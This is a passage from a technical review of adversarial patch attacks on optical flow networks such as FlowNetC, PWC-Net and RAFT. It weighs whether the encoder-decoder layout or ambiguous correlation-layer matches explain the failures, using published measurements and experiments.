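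So FlowNetC has enough reach for one small patch to disturb half the image, although *Shallow may be better* notes that the area with a real influence is typically smaller than the calculated field. The encoder provides only part of this reach, since more than half of the 575 pixels come from the correlation layer's search range. Without that search range, the same patch could affect only about 19% of the coarsest map.

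### Amplification in the decoder

A deconvolution layer enlarges a feature map. It multiplies the features at each coarse position by a grid of weights, places the result on a finer map and adds the values where neighbouring results overlap. Uneven overlaps can leave a checkerboard pattern, which Ranjan and colleagues found in every network whose feature maps they examined.

In FlowNetC, the first two deconvolutions raise the average response under attack from 196.5 to 3,035.6, a factor of about 15. The encoder amplifies the response too, raising it by a factor of 30 from 6.6 just after the correlation layer. Ranjan and colleagues observed that the deconvolutions also narrow the affected area somewhat.

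The flow-prediction layers undo that narrowing. At each resolution, the decoder combines its enlarged features with encoder features of the same size and an enlarged copy of the coarser flow. Each prediction then draws on both the encoder's widespread disturbance and the decoder's strong one. A single wrong vector in the coarsest flow map covers a block of 64 × 64 pixels, and the next prediction starts from an enlarged copy of it.

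FlowNetC also has no good way to detect the mistake, because it compares the two frames only once, in the correlation layer. All the matching information that rejoins in the decoder comes from that comparison, so if the patch corrupts it, the finer stages receive corrupted information. This is probably the best argument against the encoder-decoder layout, and it depends more on the lack of a second comparison than on how large the numbers become.

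### How a pyramid can contain an error

Pyramid networks, by contrast, warp the second frame and compare it with the first again at every level. If the flow is wrong, the warped frame doesn't line up with the first, and the next level can measure the misalignment and correct it.

For example, suppose that nothing moves but a coarse level of PWC-Net predicts 40 pixels to the right. Warping then puts the content of the second frame 40 pixels out of place. At one-sixteenth resolution, PWC-Net's search of 4 positions covers 64 pixels in each direction, so it can find the correct match and cancel the false motion. At quarter resolution the search covers only 16 pixels, so it is too late to correct the whole error there in one step. Ranjan and colleagues saw a correction of this kind in the Zero-Flow test. The average size of PWC-Net's predicted flow at each level was:

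| Resolution of the prediction | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 1/32 | 250.9 | 38.2 |
| 1/16 | 31.1 | 2.4 |
| 1/8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1/4 | 0.0 | 0.02 |

The column labels assume that the two runs are in the same order as for FlowNetC. Whichever order is correct, PWC-Net predicts large false motion at the coarse levels and almost none at the finest, both with and without the patch. Noise is a likely cause, because each coarse feature vector summarises thousands of random pixels and probably looks much like its neighbours. At finer levels, individual specks make each position easier to recognise.

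An image pyramid such as SpyNet's may also help because shrinking the image blurs the patch. At one-sixteenth of the original width, a 51-pixel patch is about 3 pixels across, and most of its fine pattern has averaged out. The full pattern appears only at the finer levels, where the network is designed to make small corrections.

A pyramid doesn't guarantee recovery, though, as Teed and Deng argued when they designed RAFT. The finer levels can correct an error only if the right match is within their search range and distinguishable from other candidates. Correction is fairly easy in the noise test because the frames are identical and full of fine detail.

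Schrodi and colleagues dispute the encoder-decoder explanation and blame the correlation layer, but they accept that a pyramid may help and that the decoder may amplify the damage. They compare the cause to heavy rain and the pyramid to a dam that can prevent a flood.

### FlowNet2 and Back2Future

The *Supplementary Material* to the 2019 paper contains the same measurements for two more networks. In FlowNet2, the FlowNetC at the start of the stack produced flow with an average size of 34.2, evidently with the patch present. The first FlowNetS after it reduced this to 10.6 and the second to 3.0. The flow from the small-motion network stayed at 0.0. The final fusion network then produced flow with an average size of 1,221.9.

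The drop from 34.2 to 3.0 supports the argument for repeated comparison. FlowNet2 is not a pyramid, but its warping between stages lets each FlowNetS correct the flow it receives. The fusion network is itself a small encoder-decoder with a different role. According to Ilg and colleagues, it takes the flows from the stack and the small-motion network, their magnitudes and the brightness errors that remain after warping, shrinks this input twice and expands it to full resolution. Ranjan and colleagues found that it dramatically amplified the damage.

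This probably does not happen to the same extent in street scenes. On KITTI, the universal patch gave FlowNet2 an average error of at most 36 pixels. The incorrect input scaling in the 2019 tests may also have affected the fusion network. Schrodi and colleagues found that those tests scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, whereas FlowNet2 was trained on values between 0 and 1 with the average colour subtracted. With the 2019 scaling, a 102-pixel patch at the worst position raised FlowNet2's error from 11.82 to 27.59 pixels, but with the correct scaling the error rose only from 10.07 to 12.40. The correction removed most of FlowNet2's apparent weakness, which leaves FlowNetC as the only one of the original five networks that clearly fails.

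Back2Future's responses stayed at or below 0.2 in every layer, with and without the patch, except for a final flow of 2.0 in one run. Its coarse predictions were reasonable, so a pyramid does not have to produce large coarse errors. Ranjan and colleagues published no feature maps for SpyNet, so their evidence that a pyramid recovers from large coarse errors comes only from PWC-Net.

### The three diagnosed weaknesses

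Ranjan and colleagues drew three conclusions about flow networks from the test:

- **Uneven responses.** The networks are not spatially invariant. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, and noise is much the same everywhere, but the feature maps still varied across the image without a patch.
- **Coarse errors.** Pyramid networks predict large false motion at coarse resolutions but are able to recover.
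- **Amplification.** Deconvolution layers amplify responses and produce checkerboard patterns.

They argue that patches exploit these weaknesses, but none of the weaknesses distinguishes the networks that failed from those that resisted. Uneven responses appeared in every network they examined, including PWC-Net and Back2Future. PWC-Net's deconvolution layers also amplify responses, with and without the patch, and the coarse errors occurred in a network that resisted the attack. A combined explanation works better, in which many networks amplify disturbances but only some compare the frames again afterwards.

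The Autonomous Vision Group, the Tübingen laboratory of one of the researchers, puts more weight on the responses without a patch in its plain-language account. The group writes that identical frames should produce no activity in the layers, and that the activity they do produce may be one of the main reasons for the networks' weakness. The measurements don't fit this well. FlowNetC is the vulnerable network, yet without a patch none of its stages averaged more than 0.2, while PWC-Net reached 250.9. Some activity is also necessary, because a correlation layer should give identical feature vectors a high score.

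The 2019 paper recommends building classical ideas such as image pyramids and correlations into flow networks. The results support using pyramids, since all three pyramid networks resisted the patches. They give little support for using correlations, because FlowNetC has a correlation layer and was vulnerable to the patches, while SpyNet has none and resisted them.

### What feature maps can and cannot establish

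Feature maps show where a network's responses change when the patch is present. In FlowNetC, they show that the damage spreads away from the patch before the last layer. They also help identify stages to examine more closely, but are less suited to finding the stage at fault.

One reason is that Ranjan and colleagues adjusted the contrast of each map separately, so a faint disturbance can look as bright as a strong one. The average norms help, but they are hard to compare between layers. Multiplying a layer's weights and constant terms by ten and dividing the weights applied to its output by ten would make its norm ten times larger without changing the predicted flow. Comparing the same layer with and without the patch avoids this problem.

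A more basic difficulty is that each layer works on the output of earlier ones. If the correlation layer passes on misleading scores, the later layers' outputs will look abnormal even if those layers are working as trained. The rise from 0.1 at the correlation layer to thousands in the decoder could therefore mean that the decoder creates the problem or that it amplifies one already present in the scores.

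Telling these explanations apart requires changing one part of the network, keeping the rest, and seeing whether the damage goes away. The Zero-Flow test changes only the input, so it can't do this. Comparing FlowNetC with FlowNetS, which has a similar encoder-decoder but no correlation layer, comes closer. FlowNetS is fairly robust. Schrodi and colleagues went further and replaced the attacked features inside FlowNetC with unattacked ones, one component at a time.

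## The case that ambiguous matches in the cost volume cause the error

Schrodi and colleagues argue that the correlation layer causes the error. They support this by swapping attacked features for clean ones, taking measurements inside three networks, and testing a patch that they drew by hand.

Their explanation has four steps:

1. Optimised patches contain self-similar patterns.
2. Each of FlowNetC's feature vectors describes such a small area that the whole area can lie inside the patch. Feature vectors from different parts of the pattern then come out nearly identical.
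3. The correlation layer compares these vectors and gives high scores to many displacements, of which at most one is right.
4. Later layers combine the scores from many positions. The false matches outnumber the true ones, so the false signal spreads into the surrounding area.

The evidence for the first step is mostly visual. Schrodi and colleagues point out repeated patterns in an optimised patch, but they don't measure how self-similar it is. Their results with a different attack give some support. They optimised a single faint pattern to add to every pixel of every frame, and the pattern for PWC-Net also had clearly visible repeats, although the procedure didn't require them.

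### Matching scores in one dimension

A small invented example shows why repeats matter. In a row of pixels, white counts as 1 and black as −1. The feature vector at a position is the three values in a window around it. Nothing moves between the frames, so the correct displacement is 0. The score for a candidate displacement is the dot product of the two windows, which is 3 if every pixel matches and −3 if every pixel differs.

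The pixels in the first row are black, black, white, white, black, white, black. The three-pixel window around the middle pixel contains white, white, black, a sequence that occurs nowhere else in the row. The second row is a patch of seven one-pixel stripes, starting and ending with white. The window around its middle pixel contains white, black, white, which occurs three times in the row.

In the third case, the window grows to 13 pixels and covers the whole striped patch plus three pixels on either side. Pixels now surround the patch, in the order white, white, black, black, white on its left and white, white, black, black, black on its right.

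| Displacement | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive row, 3-pixel window | −3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Stripes, 3-pixel window | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Stripes with surroundings, 13-pixel window | −1 | −5 | 13 | −3 | 1 |

The distinctive row has one clear peak, at the correct displacement. The stripes reach the top score at every period, which is two pixels here, so displacements of −2, 0 and 2 all score the same. With the wider window, the correct displacement scores highest, at 13, while a shift of two pixels to the right scores 1. That shift still lines up most of the stripes with other stripes, which adds 5, but the surroundings no longer match, and the other eight products add up to −4.

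In an actual attack, the street usually moves while the patch stays still relative to the camera, so a wide window contains two motions and no single displacement matches all of it. A trained network also compares learned features instead of raw pixels, and these features can give more weight to the informative parts of the window.

### From false matches to false flow

Fischer and colleagues designed FlowNetC to search 160 pixels in each direction, a range that can produce many false matches. The network compares each position with 441 candidates spaced 16 pixels apart. For a position at the centre of a round 102-pixel patch, 13 of those candidates have a receptive field that lies entirely inside the patch. If the patch has vertical stripes that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels, all 13 get the same score.

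Fischer and colleagues published pictures of the 256 filters that FlowNetC's next layer applies to these correlation scores. Each filter covers all 441 displacements, and different filters respond to different directions and sizes of motion. A single peak should mainly activate the filters for one motion, but thirteen peaks would probably activate filters for many motions at once, making the response both strong and contradictory.

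If a later layer adds up scores over an area, the patch's scores can outweigh a correct match nearby. Suppose the layer adds the scores from ten positions, five on the striped patch and five on the road next to it. The road moves one step to the right. Asphalt has little contrast, so each road position scores only 1 at that displacement and 0 elsewhere. The patch positions have the scores from the table. The totals at −2, 0 and 2 are then 15 each. At 1, the correct displacement for the road, the road positions add 5 and the patch positions subtract 15, so the total is −10. A flow vector for the road that depends on these totals will be wrong, even though each road position had an unambiguous match.

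This would make weakly textured areas the easiest to corrupt. Schrodi and colleagues saw something similar when they added their faint patterns to whole frames. The networks were mostly robust, but in some frames the flow got noticeably worse, particularly where there were dark, uniform areas such as shadows. The researchers suggest that an attacker could exploit such areas by overwriting the weak true signal with ambiguous matches.

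### Receptive fields before matching

PWC-Net and RAFT also have correlation layers, and both are far more robust than FlowNetC. Schrodi and colleagues attribute this to the receptive field before matching, which works like the window in the example. The table gives the width of the receptive field at the first correlation layer, the resolution of the map, and the number of candidates per position.

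| Network | Receptive field before first matching | Resolution | Candidates per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 pixels | 1/8 | 441 |
| RAFT | 106 pixels | 1/8 | 7,680 on a 1280 × 384 frame |
| PWC-Net | 631 pixels | 1/64 | 81 |

A 102-pixel patch can easily fill FlowNetC's receptive field but not RAFT's, which is 4 pixels wider than the patch, so every feature vector in RAFT can include at least a little of the street. Even the 153-pixel patch covers RAFT's square field completely only when the two are almost exactly centred on each other, because the patch is round. RAFT therefore hasn't been tested with a patch that fills its field at many positions, and a larger patch would be a stronger test of the explanation.

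FlowNetC and RAFT are useful to compare because they match features at the same resolution. *Learning Optical Flow from a Few Matches* attributes RAFT's one-eighth resolution to memory, since an all-pairs cost volume grows with the square of the number of positions. RAFT has about 17 times as many candidates per position as FlowNetC, and so more opportunities for a false match. Its resistance to the attack suggests that the number of candidates matters less than how well the features distinguish them. Schrodi and colleagues add that RAFT averages its cost volume over larger blocks, which widens its effective field further.

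PWC-Net's receptive field is so wide because the network makes its first comparison on a very coarse map. *Models Matter, So Does Training* (2018) explains that one position at the top of a pyramid with L levels corresponds to 2^(L−1) pixels of the image, or 64 pixels for seven levels. Sun and colleagues describe two convolutional layers per level, which would give a field of 379 pixels with 3 × 3 kernels, while the figure of 631 matches three layers per level. Both fields are much wider than any of the patches.

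However, PWC-Net matches again at every finer level, and its receptive field shrinks each time. The calculated width is 631 pixels at the coarsest level, then 311, 151, 71 and 31 at the next four. At the last level, the field is no wider than FlowNetC's, so a 102-pixel patch can fill it just as easily. The wide field at the coarsest level therefore can't fully explain PWC-Net's resistance.

The short search range at the finer levels probably provides the rest of PWC-Net's robustness. At quarter resolution, a false match in PWC-Net can be at most 16 pixels away horizontally or vertically, compared with 160 in FlowNetC. The short range reduces PWC-Net's accuracy only slightly. Sun and colleagues found that even a range of 2 positions per level could handle motions of up to 200 pixels.

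### The distance between attacked and clean features

If the correlation layer turns a local pattern into widespread ambiguity, its output should change much more under attack than its input does. Schrodi and colleagues tested this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of data points are. If x and x′ are points from the first set, y and y′ are points from the second, and k is a function that gives a high value to similar points, then

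MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y).

When the two sets follow the same distribution, points from different sets are on average as similar as points from the same set, so the three terms cancel to zero. The value rises as the distributions become more different.

Schrodi and colleagues compared features from clean frames with features from frames containing an optimised 102-pixel patch. In FlowNetC, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets rose from 0.246 before the correlation layer to 3.331 after it. They also plotted the features, averaging each feature map over all its positions so that each image pair became one point. In the FlowNetC plots, the two sets are close together before the layer and clearly separate after it. In PWC-Net and RAFT, the sets stayed close after the first correlation layer, and the MMD stayed similar.

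FlowNetC's search range might explain the rise even without a self-similar pattern. Before matching, a 102-pixel patch can influence only about 3.5% of the positions on the map. After matching, every position within 160 pixels of the patch has at least one matching score that involves the patch. For a patch in the middle of the frame, that is about a third of all positions. The average output could therefore change more simply because the patch can affect more positions.

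RAFT is a good test of this alternative. It compares every position with every other, so the patch contributes to scores across the entire frame, yet RAFT's features hardly separate. Wide reach is therefore not enough to produce FlowNetC's result. The scores themselves must be unusual, as the ambiguous-match explanation predicts.

The measurements are less informative about the size and location of the damage. MMD depends on the scale of the features and the choice of k, so a 13-fold rise doesn't mean 13 times as much damage. Averaging over positions also discards where in the frame the scores changed.

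### A striped patch drawn by hand

If a patch is effective because its pattern repeats, an attacker shouldn't need to optimise it. Schrodi and colleagues drew a round patch of narrow, vertical black and white stripes without using a network to calculate changes to its pixels or try out different versions. The table gives FlowNetC's error on KITTI 2015 with the patch at the median and worst positions. Without a patch, the error is 11.50 pixels.

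| Striped patch | Share of image | Median position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 px | 0.1% | 11.66 | 16.66 |
| 51 px | 0.5% | 15.81 | 29.08 |
| 102 px | 2.1% | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| 153 px | 4.8% | 30.97 | 52.27 |

At 102 pixels, the stripes double the error at the median position and quadruple it at the worst. The error must spread beyond the patch, because in the worst case an increase confined to the patch would have to average about 2,100 pixels, which is longer than the image diagonal.

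The stripes do nearly as much harm as a patch optimised for the network. Optimised patches at their worst positions gave FlowNetC an error of 52.66 pixels when they were 102 pixels wide and 51.99 pixels when they were 153 pixels wide. The striped patch produced 84% of the optimised patch's increase in error at the smaller size and slightly more than 100% at the larger. With the incorrect input scaling from the 2019 tests, the optimised patches produced errors of 94.51 and 197.00 pixels.

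The effect of patch size fits the explanation only roughly. The 25-pixel patch is narrower than FlowNetC's 31-pixel receptive field, so every feature vector includes some of the surroundings, and the median error barely changes. But the worst-case error still rises by about 5 pixels, some of which may come from the patch covering part of the scene. The 51-pixel patch fills the whole field at only about one position, yet it raises the worst-case error to 2.5 times its original value, so the pattern evidently doesn't have to fill the field. Pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge, so feature vectors that are mostly stripes may still be hard to tell apart.

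This experiment shows that stripes are enough to make FlowNetC fail. It is weaker evidence about how the optimised patches work, because two patterns could cause similar error in different ways. But a shared cause is likely, because the error matches closely and the optimised patches contain visible repeats.

### Contrast, stripe width and orientation

Schrodi and colleagues then varied the stripes to see which properties matter, again using FlowNetC and the worst position in each frame.

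To test contrast, they fixed one colour at black or white and moved the other towards it in steps. The error grew with contrast, and they describe the growth as exponential. This is probably because the correlation score is a product of two feature vectors that isn't divided by their lengths, so stronger features give higher scores. In the earlier example, stripes of 0.5 and −0.5 would still have a peak at every period, but each peak would reach 0.75 instead of 3.

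The result also shows that self-similarity alone isn't enough. A plain grey disc looks the same after any small shift, which makes it more self-similar than stripes, but patches with little contrast did much less harm. False matches apparently need to be strong as well as numerous. Training may also make plain patches less harmful, because ordinary images contain many blank walls and areas of sky, and a network can learn to fill in their motion from the surroundings. Fine, high-contrast stripes are rarer in those images, so a network has less chance to learn to handle them.

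Schrodi and colleagues tried stripes up to 50 pixels wide and found that the attack became weaker as the stripes got wider. This follows from the matching account. Stripes 4 pixels wide repeat every 8 pixels, so more than 12 periods fit across a 102-pixel patch. Stripes 40 pixels wide repeat only every 80 pixels, and a 31-pixel receptive field can lie inside a single stripe, where there are no edges. Wide black and white stripes have the same contrast as narrow ones, so contrast alone doesn't explain the damage.

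Rotating the patch showed that its stripes did the most harm when they were vertical or horizontal, and less at angles in between. One possible reason is that FlowNetC's candidate matches lie on a square grid. If vertical stripes repeat every 8 pixels, a step of 16 pixels to the side lands on an identical part of the pattern. If the stripes run diagonally, the same step covers about 1.4 periods and lands on a different part, so fewer candidates match exactly.

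Schrodi and colleagues found that other colour pairs worked too, such as red and blue, green and violet, and violet and orange, though some did less damage than black and white. They also noticed that the patch did more harm in parts of the frame with no motion.

Scheurer and colleagues observe that optimised patches often contain large changes of colour, which agrees with the contrast test. But they also attacked networks protected by filters that look for abrupt brightness changes and darken or paint over those areas. To get past the filters, they optimised patches with an added penalty on abrupt changes. The resulting patches were smooth and still corrupted FlowNetC's flow with either filter in place. Sharp stripes are therefore an effective pattern for attacking FlowNetC, but probably not the only one.

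### A motion statistic in a model of fly vision

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) also produced a failure by manipulating the input without access to the network. It tested FlyNet, whose connections follow the mapped wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. FlyNet has 45,669 model neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 adjustable parameters, which earlier researchers had trained to estimate optical flow on *Sintel*.

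The collision-detection task was to predict whether an approaching object would hit the model fly or narrowly miss it. A small additional network made this prediction from the activity of FlyNet's motion-detecting neurons. The attack changed the texture on the object's surface instead of adding a patch to the image.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues first optimised the texture against the network, so that FlyNet missed real collisions. They noticed that these textures reversed a simple statistic of the input, the Hassenstein–Reichardt correlation, which is a standard model of how insects detect motion. For neighbouring points i and j, with i closer to the centre of the view, it is the average of

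C_i(t − τ) · C_j(t) − C_j(t − τ) · C_i(t),

where C is the brightness at a point minus the average brightness of the view, and τ is a short delay, here 80 milliseconds. If a bright spot passes from i to j, the first product is large and the statistic is positive, which indicates that the object is expanding and therefore approaching. A negative value indicates contraction.

They then optimised the texture to minimise this statistic, without using the network. With this texture, FlyNet's predicted probability of a collision fell to about 0.3, although the object was on course to hit. When they maximised the statistic instead, the probability stayed above 0.8. Changing this one property of the input was enough to cause the failure.

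To test whether the textures' unfamiliarity explained the result, Garcia-Duran and colleagues also looked for small changes to a harmful texture that would restore the correct answer. The restored textures were as far from the training examples as the harmful ones, but FlyNet handled them correctly. Schrodi and colleagues similarly think that patches mainly make local matching harder.

The correlation layer and the fly's motion detectors both multiply signals from different places and times, so a pattern can mislead either of them without being tailored to a particular network. Stripes mislead the correlation layer by creating several equally strong matches, while the harmful textures reverse the sign of the fly's motion signal. Garcia-Duran and colleagues measured a single hit-or-miss decision about a textured object, so their experiment doesn't bear on why errors spread across a flow field,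 but it adds to the evidence that an input statistic can be enough to fool a motion network.

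## Where the two explanations disagree and what the experiments show

Ranjan and colleagues blame the encoder-decoder layout for the spreading error, while Schrodi and colleagues blame ambiguous matches from the correlation layer. FlowNetC has both an encoder-decoder and a correlation layer that compares small areas, so its failure fits both explanations.

### An encoder-decoder without a correlation layer

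FlowNetS has much the same encoder-decoder layout as FlowNetC but no correlation layer. If that layout were enough to spread the error, FlowNetS should fail similarly. Schrodi and colleagues optimised patches for FlowNetS and five other networks, and tried their hand-drawn stripes on all six. The table gives errors on KITTI 2015 with 102-pixel patches.

| Network | No patch | Optimised patch, worst position | Stripes, worst position | Stripes, median position |
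|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 | 23.41 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 | 14.64 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 | 12.08 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 27.46 | 23.28 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 | 12.02 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 | 5.49 |

The optimised patch raised FlowNetC's error by 41.16 pixels but FlowNetS's by only 3.02, less than it raised PWC-Net's. An encoder-decoder is therefore not enough to make a network fail. Ranjan and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their own Zero-Flow test, where the FlowNetS networks inside FlowNet2 seemed less vulnerable than its FlowNetC.

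The figure of 17.35 slightly overstates FlowNetS's robustness. Stripes raised its error more than the patch optimised against it did, so the optimisation must have missed a stronger pattern. Even so, stripes raised the error by only 5.77 pixels at the worst position and 0.31 at the median.

One detail in these results favours the encoder-decoder explanation. As the striped patch grows from 25 to 153 pixels, FlowNetS's worst-case error rises from 15.66 to 22.32, whereas PWC-Net's peaks at 16.87 with the 102-pixel patch and then falls slightly. The encoder-decoder may let some of the error spread, but Schrodi and colleagues included the patch area in their scores, so it's impossible to tell from the averages where the extra error is.

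FlowNetS lacks not only FlowNetC's correlation layer but also its explicit search over 160 pixels in each direction, so a patch can't affect distant positions by appearing among their candidate matches. The comparison shows that the layout alone does little harm, but not whether it worsens the error once a correlation layer has supplied bad scores.

### The effect of the wrong input scaling

Part of the 2019 contrast came from the incorrect input scaling for FlowNetC and FlowNet2. Schrodi and colleagues measured the worst-case error with both scalings.

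| Network and scaling | No patch | 102 px | 153 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, 2019 scaling | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, correct scaling | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, 2019 scaling | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2, correct scaling | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

Correct scaling halves the rise in FlowNetC's error caused by the 102-pixel patch and removes nearly 80% of the rise caused by the 153-pixel patch. FlowNetC still fails, so the central finding from 2019 still holds. For FlowNet2, the correction removes 85% of the rise with the smaller patch and 89% with the larger.

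The mistake probably had such a large effect because it doubled the contrast. Black and white pixel values differed by 1 in training and by 2 in the tests. If features grow roughly in proportion to contrast, doubling the contrast makes a matching score about four times as large, because the score multiplies two features. This agrees with the finding that stripes do more damage as their contrast increases.

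FlowNet2 recovers less fully than it appears to in the second table. With correct scaling, 102-pixel stripes still more than doubled its error at the worst position, to 21.63 pixels, and 153-pixel stripes raised even its median error to 13.84 pixels. FlowNet2 is therefore moderately vulnerable, which isn't surprising because its first stage is a FlowNetC. Its optimised patches were much less harmful than the worst ones available.

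At the worst position, 102-pixel stripes raise the error most in FlowNetC, followed by FlowNet2, FlowNetS, PWC-Net, SpyNet and RAFT. The three networks with an encoder-decoder layout still have the largest increases, as Ranjan and colleagues would expect. But the increase for FlowNetS is only 1.45 pixels larger than for PWC-Net, while FlowNetC and FlowNet2, which contains a FlowNetC, have much larger increases than either.

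### Swapping clean features into FlowNetC

Schrodi and colleagues then looked for the point at which the damage enters FlowNetC. They did this by replacing attacked features with clean ones:

1. Paste a 102-pixel patch of random noise into both frames at a random position, run FlowNetC and save its feature maps.
2. Put an optimised patch of the same size in the same place and run FlowNetC again.
3. During this second run, overwrite the output of one component with the saved maps, let the rest of the network continue as normal, and measure the error.

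The comparison is fair because the noise patch hides the same piece of street as the optimised patch, so swapping one for the other doesn't uncover any of the scene.

| Output overwritten with clean features | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 25.95 |
| Encoder, just before the correlation layer | 11.31 |
| Correlation layer | 12.67 |
| Side branch past the correlation layer | 28.36 |

Replacing the attacked features before the correlation layer with clean ones removes the effect, but Schrodi and colleagues call this trivial, since nearly everything later in the network depends on those features. Replacing only the correlation layer's matching scores is more informative. If 11.31 is the lowest error that a swap could achieve, this alone removes 91% of the damage. Cleaning the side branch slightly increases the error, possibly because the later layers then receive scores from one pair of images and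 features from another.

When only the scores are clean, the side branch still carries the attacked features into the rest of the encoder-decoder, yet the error barely rises. This is evidence against the idea that the encoder spreads the patch's influence simply because the patch looks strange.

The swap shows less precisely what goes wrong during matching. FlowNetC's side branch carries features of the first frame only, so the second frame can influence the later layers only through the correlation scores. Any attack that works by confusing the matching must therefore act through those scores. The correlation layer has no weights of its own, so any fault attributed to it belongs to the layer and the encoder before it in combination.

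The decoder's contribution remains unmeasured. Clean scores contain no disturbance for the decoder to amplify, so the error would fall whether the decoder normally multiplies a disturbance by 15 or passes it on unchanged.

### Widening the view before matching

If FlowNetC's features are too alike because each one describes too small an area, enlarging that area should fix the problem. Schrodi and colleagues built versions of FlowNetC that kept the encoder's first 7 × 7 layer but varied the size and number of the layers between it and the correlation layer. Adding one 3 × 3 layer at each of the three resolutions widens the receptive field by 4, 8 and 16 pixels, or 28 in total.

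| Kernel | Layers per resolution | Receptive field before matching (px) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 × 5 (original FlowNetC) | 1 | 31 |
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 47 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 75 |
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 87 |
| 3 × 3 (Robust FlowNetC) | 4 | 103 |

The worst-case error generally fell as the receptive field grew, but it rose at the two versions with 5 × 5 kernels. The 31-pixel version did worse than the 19-pixel one, and the 87-pixel version did worse than the 75-pixel one, so width can't be the only property that affects the error. The 87-pixel encoder has fewer layers than the 75-pixel one, which might explain the second rise, but depth can't explain the first because the 19- and 31-pixel encoders have the same number of layers.

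The widest version, Robust FlowNetC, resists patches about as well as PWC-Net. Its error without a patch is 9.95 pixels. Stripes 102 pixels wide raised this to 13.08 at the worst position, compared with 46.12 for the original FlowNetC. Robust FlowNetC's error rose to 12.16 with a patch optimised for the direction of the error, and to 12.54 with one optimised for its squared size.

An optimised attack can fail even when harmful patterns exist, because the network's gradients can be a poor guide to which way to change the pixels. The stripes don't rely on gradients, so their failure is better evidence that the network is robust.

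Schrodi and colleagues also let the patch move by up to 50 pixels between frames and rotate by any angle. Robust FlowNetC estimated the patch's movement correctly but not its rotation, and the flow around the patch changed little. The distance between its attacked and clean features (MMD) fell from 0.012 before the correlation layer to 0.007 after it, whereas in FlowNetC it rose sharply.

Independent outside-patch tests by Scheurer and colleagues support this result. FlowNetC scored 73.74 pixels, while Robust FlowNetC scored 1.78, close to SpyNet's 1.48 and slightly better than PWC-Net's 2.17.

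Besides giving Robust FlowNetC a new encoder, Schrodi and colleagues trained it with most of RAFT's recipe, including its optimiser, its step-size schedule, its random alterations of the training images and a different way of setting the initial weights. They did this because they expected a more accurate network to handle a difficult pattern better. Comparing the finished network with the original FlowNetC therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the wider field.

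Scaling the patch to each network's receptive field suggests that something besides the wider field also made Robust FlowNetC more robust. A 51-pixel striped patch is about 1.6 times as wide as FlowNetC's field, and a 153-pixel one is about 1.5 times as wide as Robust FlowNetC's. If only this ratio mattered, the two patches should do similar harm, but they raised FlowNetC's worst-case error by 17.58 pixels and Robust FlowNetC's by only 3.69. The new training or the extra layers may account for the difference.

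The versions with other encoders reduce this doubt but don't remove it. Schrodi and colleagues plotted the original FlowNetC separately from the version with a 31-pixel field, so the 31-pixel version appears to be the original design retrained. It is one of the two peaks, which suggests that the encoder still matters when the training is the same.

Dilation, which leaves gaps between a layer's weights, also widens the field, without adding layers. If every layer before matching has a dilation rate of d, FlowNetC's field is 30d + 1 pixels wide. Schrodi and colleagues tried rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which give fields of 31, 61, 121 and 241 pixels. The highest rate gives the altered FlowNetC that 102-pixel optimised patches harmed hardly more than noise patches did. With 153-pixel patches, the errors were similarly close, at 22.66 and 22.30.

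This supports the explanation based on field width, since depth stayed the same. But the network's error without any patch rose from 11.50 to 18.81 pixels, so Schrodi and colleagues recommend adding layers instead.

### Making RAFT vulnerable

In the reverse experiment, Schrodi and colleagues tried to make a robust network, RAFT, fail. They gave it FlowNetC's original encoder, which reduces its receptive field before matching from 106 pixels to 31. They also removed the context encoder, which gives RAFT information about the first frame that doesn't come from matching. They trained versions with each change alone and with both, all with RAFT's training recipe, and attacked them with stripes. The table gives the results for 102-pixel patches.

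| Version of RAFT | No patch | Median position | Worst position | Rise at worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 | 2.83 |
| No context encoder | 6.88 | 6.43 | 10.09 | 3.21 |
| FlowNetC's encoder | 5.84 | 5.78 | 10.50 | 4.66 |
| Both changes | 6.33 | 7.03 | 19.12 | 12.79 |

Removing the context encoder alone hardly affects robustness. The resulting error of 10.09 is higher than RAFT's 8.69 mainly because this version is less accurate to begin with. Switching to FlowNetC's encoder alone does somewhat more harm. Both changes together produce a rise in error about two and a half times the roughly 5 pixels expected if their effects simply added up.

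A single cause doesn't easily explain this result. With a narrow receptive field before matching, RAFT's correlation layer receives the same kind of local features as FlowNetC's, which should have been enough to make RAFT fail. RAFT's error rose, but no more than PWC-Net's does under a patch optimised for PWC-Net. The context encoder apparently lets the later stages recover from many of the bad matches, perhaps because it provides information about the boundary between the patch and the street. The ambiguity becomes serious only when the network has no good second source of information.

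FlowNetC's side branch also carries first-frame features past the matching stage, but it doesn't protect the network from patch attacks. Those features come from the same narrow encoder that feeds the matching stage, and FlowNetC uses them only once. RAFT has a separate encoder for these features and uses its output in every iteration.

The table also shows that RAFT's training recipe does not make a network robust by itself. The version with both changes was trained with it and still failed at bad positions, so the recipe is less likely to be the main reason for Robust FlowNetC's success. Accuracy on ordinary frames is a poor guide to robustness. RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder is as accurate without a patch as the unchanged network (5.84 against 5.86 pixels), so a standard benchmark would not have revealed that it was more fragile.

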